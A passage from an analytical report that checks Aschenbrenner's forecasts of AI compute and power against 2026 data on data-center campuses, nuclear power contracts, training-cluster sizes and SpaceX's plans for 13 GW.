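The other campuses depend mostly on utilities. New Carlisle gets its electricity from Indiana Michigan Power, which owns a large nuclear plant, so some of the electricity on that grid is nuclear without any special contract. Microsoft's Fairwater sites near Atlanta and in Wisconsin also use the grid. Microsoft said it chose the Atlanta site partly because the grid supply was reliable enough that the GPUs didn't need on-site backup generation. Abilene combines a grid connection with an on-site gas plant of about 360 MW.

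These sites complicate Aschenbrenner's claim about power. Power was scarce enough in Memphis and central Ohio that companies built their own plants, but Amazon reached a gigawatt in Indiana with power from a utility. Where the grid could not keep up, companies got power sooner by spending money and accepting legal risk.

### Nuclear contracts

A nuclear deal for AI can mean buying the output of a running reactor, paying to restart a closed one, or supporting the construction of a new one. Buying from a running reactor may keep it from closing, but it adds no electricity to the grid. The megawatts and dates below come from the companies' announcements or latest updates on the deals, through January 2026.

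| Buyer and source | Type | Capacity | Planned delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Susquehanna (Pennsylvania) | Existing output | Up to 1,920 MW | In stages, full amount by 2032 |
| Meta, Clinton (Illinois) | Existing output, with a 30 MW upgrade | 1,121 MW | From June 2027 |
| Meta, Perry and Davis-Besse (Ohio) | Existing output | 2,176 MW | From late 2026 |
| Meta, upgrades at three Vistra plants | Added output at existing reactors | 433 MW | Early 2030s, complete by 2034 |
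| Microsoft, Three Mile Island Unit 1 (Pennsylvania) | Restart | 835 MW | 2027, originally 2028 |
| Meta, TerraPower | New reactors | Up to 690 MW from the first two | As early as 2032 |
| Meta, Oklo (Ohio) | New reactors | Up to 1,200 MW | First phase as early as 2030, complete by 2034 |

Aschenbrenner mentioned Amazon's arrangement at the Susquehanna nuclear plant in 2024, when Amazon had just bought a data center campus beside it. Amazon originally planned to take power directly from the reactors. In November 2024, federal regulators rejected a request to raise the direct supply from 300 to 480 MW, after other utilities objected that Amazon would avoid its share of grid costs. In June 2025, Amazon and the plant's owner, Talen Energy, signed a new agreement that sends the electricity through the grid. The campus is a real case of nuclear power for data centers, but it was not among the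 five largest AI campuses in late November 2026.

Microsoft signed its 20-year agreement to buy power from Three Mile Island with the plant's owner, Constellation, in September 2024. The reactor closed in 2019 for economic reasons and is not the one that partly melted down in 1979. Constellation later moved the restart forward from 2028 to 2027, and the federal government lent it $1 billion for the work. The electricity will go into the regional grid that runs from the mid-Atlantic coast to parts of the Midwest, but neither of Microsoft's Fairwater sites is on that grid.

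Meta's purchases from Vistra's Perry and Davis-Besse reactors come closest to supplying one of the campuses. Both reactors feed the same regional grid as Prometheus, which Meta named among the operations that its January 2026 agreements would support. Vistra planned to begin deliveries in late 2026. But both reactors were already running, and Prometheus had only about 0.8 GW of facility power in November. None of the contracts in the table is for Colossus 2, New Carlisle or Abilene, the three campuses that had passed a gigawatt.

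Aschenbrenner's estimate that a new reactor takes a decade still looks reasonable. The last two large reactors finished in the United States, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, each took a little over ten years to build. Developers hope smaller designs will be faster. TVA recently received the first federal construction permit for one of them, at its Clinch River site in Tennessee, but DiGangi reports that TVA has "not yet decided" whether to build it.

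### AI's share of American electricity

Aschenbrenner estimated that AI worldwide would need power equal to 5% of US electricity production around 2026. He put that production at 4,250 terawatt-hours a year, so 5% is about 210 terawatt-hours, or a constant draw of 24 GW.

Epoch AI's estimate of global capacity is the closest match to what Aschenbrenner was measuring. Based on chip sales, Epoch estimated that the world's AI data centers had about 30 GW of facility power capacity at the end of 2025. At the usual average draw of 60–80%, they use 18 to 24 GW, equal to 3.7% to 4.9% of US electricity production. Some of those chips were probably not yet running, but companies have installed many more since, so Aschenbrenner's forecast of 5% for 2026 looks about right or somewhat low.

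An estimate of 5% would be too high for AI's share of US electricity. Gaffney puts data centers of all kinds at around 4 to 5%, and AI is only part of that. The seven operating campuses compared earlier, from Colossus 2 down to Colossus 1, together have about 5.1 GW of IT power. At the average use Epoch AI assumes for a hyperscaler's site, they would consume about 36 terawatt-hours a year, a little under 1% of US electricity.

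## Whether a gigawatt campus is a gigawatt training cluster

Three campuses had passed a gigawatt of facility power by late November 2026, but the largest training run with a published estimate probably drew about a quarter of a gigawatt. Aschenbrenner forecast the size of a training cluster, and a campus is not always one cluster. Its owner may divide the hardware among several models, use it to serve customers, or rent it out. A company could also join several campuses for one run, and then the largest cluster would be larger than the largest campus. Epoch AI says this is uncommon and that developers have done it only below the scale of the leading models.

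### Why distance matters

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. In each step, every chip processes its own slice of the training data and calculates how the parameters should change. The chips then combine their results and make the same update before the next step begins. Mark Russinovich, an Azure executive, explains in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that if any part of this is slow, the other chips sit idle.

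The largest models don't fit on one chip, so chips also have to pass intermediate results to each other within each step. These exchanges happen millions of times per step, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*, and even tens of meters of extra fiber cause a measurable delay.

Light takes a quarter of a microsecond to travel through 50 meters of fiber, so an extra 50 meters would add a quarter of a second to a training step that required a million exchanges in sequence. Microsoft's two Fairwater sites are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*, so a signal between them takes at least 5.6 milliseconds. A million of those in sequence would take more than an hour and a half. In practice many exchanges overlap, which shortens the delays, but no company could train a large model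 with that much traffic between cities.

Training across cities can work if the frequent exchanges stay within each site and the sites send each other only their combined updates, once per step or less often. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, an update is 2 terabytes. Sending that in ten seconds requires 1.6 terabits per second, which a single modern fiber pair can carry. A delay of a few milliseconds between sites hardly matters when the transfer takes ten seconds.

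### Microsoft's network between Atlanta and Wisconsin

Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes the Fairwater network. Each rack holds up to 72 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, which exchange data at 1.8 terabytes a second. An Ethernet network with two layers of switches connects the racks at 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) a second per GPU, one eighteenth of the speed inside a rack. Microsoft stacked the racks on two floors to shorten the cables between them.

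Microsoft says each Fairwater data center runs as a single cluster and the design can connect hundreds of thousands of GPUs. At about 2.5 H100e per GPU, the Atlanta site now has roughly 300,000 GPUs in more than 4,000 racks. Because the chips in a large job compute and wait at the same moments, the site's power draw swings. Microsoft evens it out by running extra work when the draw is low, having the GPUs limit their own power, and storing energy on site.

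A separate fiber network, which Microsoft calls the AI WAN, connects Fairwater sites to each other and to older AI supercomputers. Microsoft deployed 120,000 miles of fiber for it, increasing its total fiber mileage by more than 25% in one year. Operators can choose which traffic stays within a site and which travels between sites. Microsoft built the sites so far apart because no single location had enough land and power.

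Together, the two Fairwater sites would reach the 2026 waypoint, which neither reaches alone. Atlanta's 769,000 H100e and Wisconsin's roughly 450,000 add up to about 1.2 million, with about 1.2 GW of facility power. But neither of Microsoft's announcements names a model trained across both sites or gives the bandwidth between them. Microsoft announced the connection in November 2025, but Epoch AI shows no computing capacity at the Wisconsin site until April 2026. At the time of the announcement, Russinovich said that Microsoft had reached a scale where it needed to train across regions, and that other companies had not reached that scale.

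### Tenants, customers and experiments

Colossus 2 began as a training site. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* described it as capacity for a single training cluster. Epoch AI now lists three users: SpaceXAI itself, Anthropic, and Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. A fourth company, the AI developer Reflection, agreed to pay $150 million a month for GB300s at Colossus 2 from July 2026, according to Saleem's *SpaceX Rented Out Colossus 1 Over Its 'Mish-Mash' Of GPUs*.

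Anthropic's contract is much larger. According to SpaceX's stock market filing, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at both Colossus sites, with a lower rate in May and June 2026. Either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice.

The filing's description gives no megawatts, but the payments allow a rough estimate. In *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026) expect SpaceX to charge $30 million to $50 million a year per megawatt. At that price, Anthropic's $15 billion a year would pay for 300 to 500 MW. Colossus 1 accounts for 340 MW of that, which would leave Anthropic with at most about 160 MW at Colossus 2. Reflection would have 36 to 60 MW there. Together they would have at most about 220 MW, a little under a quarter of the site's 946 MW of IT power in the summer of 2026. If SpaceX charges them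 less, their share is larger.

Developers also have a strong financial reason not to devote a whole campus to training. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that OpenAI or Anthropic could earn more than $100 billion a year per gigawatt by selling access to its models, while renting the hardware would cost about $12 billion. If customers would buy that much, a developer would give up more than $25 billion in sales by training on a full gigawatt for three months.

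Even the hardware a company sets aside for research doesn't all go to one model. A researcher quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says AI companies put a lot of their computing power into experiments to find the best training methods. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, considers such experiments essential before a company commits to a long and expensive run.

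A million H100e would also have been a large share of any developer's total capacity until recently. OpenAI had about 1.74 million across all its sites and uses at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Anthropic had between 1.1 and 1.3 million, including about 470,000 at New Carlisle, where Epoch AI presumes Anthropic is the only or main user.

### The largest known training runs

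In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, released a year earlier, as the largest known training run, at about 5×10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and cost $490 million, based on a rental price of about $2 per H100-hour. This implies roughly 240 million H100-hours.

If the run used all 200,000 GPUs that Colossus 1 had in spring 2025, it took about 50 days and drew an average of 260 MW. A million H100e at the same efficiency could repeat the run in ten days.

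Newer models have probably used more training compute. A LessWrong post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, gives 1.3×10²⁷ operations as a guess for Anthropic's Mythos 5. At Grok 4's efficiency, a three-month run of that size would need about 290,000 H100e, less than a third of the 2026 waypoint.

Grok 5 is the best candidate for a larger run. SpaceX said in a May 2026 filing that the model was in training at Colossus 2, which then had about 560,000 H100e. In April, the blogger alby13 (2026) reported Musk's statement that the site was training seven models at once and that the first stage of training for the largest would take about two months. If that model had used the whole site for two months at Grok 4's efficiency, the total would have been about 1.7×10²⁷ operations, more than three times Grok 4's. With six other models training there, it must have used less, unless SpaceXAI gave it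 more chips after the site doubled in June. Musk said on an August call that he expected Grok 5 before the end of the year, according to SpaceX's transcript (2026).

There is less evidence about the other campuses. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the only user of New Carlisle, Meta as the only user of Prometheus, and OpenAI and Microsoft as users of both Fairwater sites. Its data don't include which models were trained at any of these sites or how many chips were used in a run.

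A June 2025 audit of Aschenbrenner's forecasts found the same difference between total capacity and single jobs. Total investment was on the forecast path. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $320 billion of capital spending that year, compared with $300 billion on his curve, although some of it was not for AI. But the largest single training job used the equivalent of 100,000 to 200,000 H100s, which was 0.17 to 0.5 orders of magnitude below the 300,000 the audit expected by then. The audit attributed the lag to networking, cooling and power rather than a chip shortage.

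Within a few months, clusters had roughly caught up with the forecast, at least in hardware. In July 2025, Colossus 1 reached 276,000 H100e, when the forecast curve was at about 300,000. Musk said the site's 230,000 GPUs were training Grok in a single supercluster, while cloud companies handled inference, according to LatestLY's *Elon Musk Says xAI's 'Colossus 1' Supercluster With 230K GPUs*. Fairwater Atlanta opened that October with 370,000 H100e, when the curve was a little under 400,000.

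Colossus 2 and Atlanta have both grown a great deal since then, but Epoch AI measures whole campuses, not individual clusters. The campuses have kept up with the forecast through November 2026, but the evidence that single clusters have kept up ends in late 2025, and the evidence for single training runs is even weaker.

### The 2028 waypoint

Aschenbrenner's next waypoint is 10 GW and 10 million H100e in about 2028. No campus that Epoch AI tracks is planned to reach anywhere near that much power. The table lists the five largest planned sites as of November 6, 2026. IT power comes from Epoch AI, and facility power is based on its standard peak PUEs.

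| Campus | Planned IT power | Planned facility power | Share of 10 GW | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 MW | 2,716 MW | 27% | 2028 |
| New Carlisle | 1,925 MW | 2,310 MW | 23% | 2028 |
| OpenAI's New Mexico campus | 1,750 MW | 2,450 MW | 25% | 2028 |
| Hyperion | 1,632 MW | 1,958 MW | 20% | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW | 2,143 MW | 21% | 2027 |

The five largest campuses in the table, which belong to five different companies, would together have about 11.6 GW. A 10 GW cluster in 2028 would therefore need most of their combined capacity.

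The chip forecast looks closer. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected Hyperion to have 3.7 million H100e in January 2028, the most of any site it tracked. That is a little over a third of the waypoint, just within the margin of half an order of magnitude that Aschenbrenner allowed for his 2030 cluster. Fairwater Wisconsin's 2.7 GW is just outside that margin for power.

Epoch AI's growth trend for the largest campus, extended beyond its data, would reach 10 million H100e in the summer of 2028, the forecast date. The construction plans fall short of that trend. Developers could still expand sites or announce new ones, but they have less than two years left, and New Carlisle took about 25 months to reach its first gigawatt.

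Power is further behind the forecast because chips have become more efficient. Epoch AI's figures for Hyperion imply about 0.44 kilowatts of IT power per H100e, roughly half what Colossus 2 needs now. At that rate, 10 million H100e would need about 5.3 GW of facility power, so a cluster could match the chip forecast with little more than half the forecast power.

### SpaceX's plan for 13 gigawatts

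SpaceX has the most ambitious plans for 2027. The company had 1.4 GW of computing capacity in mid-2026 and expected more than 2 GW by the end of the year, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors* (2026). On an earnings call in August, Musk gave a "tentative target" of 20 GW of power and cooling by the end of 2027, or close to 15 GW allowing for delays. Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis reported in November that SpaceX now expected about 13 GW in 2027.

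They think this is possible. They had already identified more than 9 GW of capacity, with 3.6 GW under construction, and more than 8 GW of power. They expect Colossus 2 alone to add nearly 2 GW in just under a year, which is more than Epoch AI expects the whole site to have when complete. They mainly cite SpaceX's speed, and say the company built MiniHard, a new building at Colossus 2, in about five months. SpaceX is also turning part of Starbase, its rocket campus in Texas, into a data center site.

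Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues had made the financial case in August, when the plan was closer to 10 GW. They put the cost at $50 billion per gigawatt and expected Nvidia to help finance the chips. They also expected AI companies to pay very high rents because so few other sites could offer large amounts of capacity within three to five months.

The finances are a reason for doubt. At $50 billion per gigawatt, 13 GW would cost $650 billion. Peers reports in *SpaceX Reports Lots of Red Ink and Makes Big Promises* that SpaceX spent $18.4 billion on capital projects in the second quarter of 2026, mostly for AI data centers, and burned $16 billion in cash on revenue of $7.8 billion. At that rate of capital spending, 13 GW would take almost nine years.

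Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues write that the rents would repay the cost in less than a year. By their own figures, it would take 12 to 20 months, excluding running costs. If new tenants get the same terms as Anthropic, they could leave with 90 days' notice, long before SpaceX had recovered its money.

Construction speed is also less certain than the case for 13 GW suggests. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues concede that building more than 10 GW in a year "will be a different story", because SpaceX will have to find land, permits and gas all over the country. Construction of MiniHard began in March 2026, and they expected it to reach 450 to 500 MW about five months later. If it is the third building in Epoch AI's count, only about 300 MW was running at the end of November. Morgan Stanley projects about 8 GW for SpaceX in 2028 and 16 GW by 2030, according to NextBigFuture's *Morgan Stanley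 Agrees SpaceX Can Deploy 8 Gigawatts of AI Data Center*.

Even 13 GW would not amount to a 10 GW training cluster. New Project Media's *Musk says SpaceX targeting 20 GW of AI power and cooling infrastructure* reports that SpaceX is reserving most of its future capacity for outside customers. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues assume it will rent out half of what it adds in 2027, which would leave about 6.5 GW of the 13 for its own models. Starbase is about 750 miles from Memphis, slightly more than the distance between Microsoft's two Fairwater sites. To train one model on 10 GW, SpaceX would have to keep most of the new hardware and train across distant sites at many times the scale of any known run.
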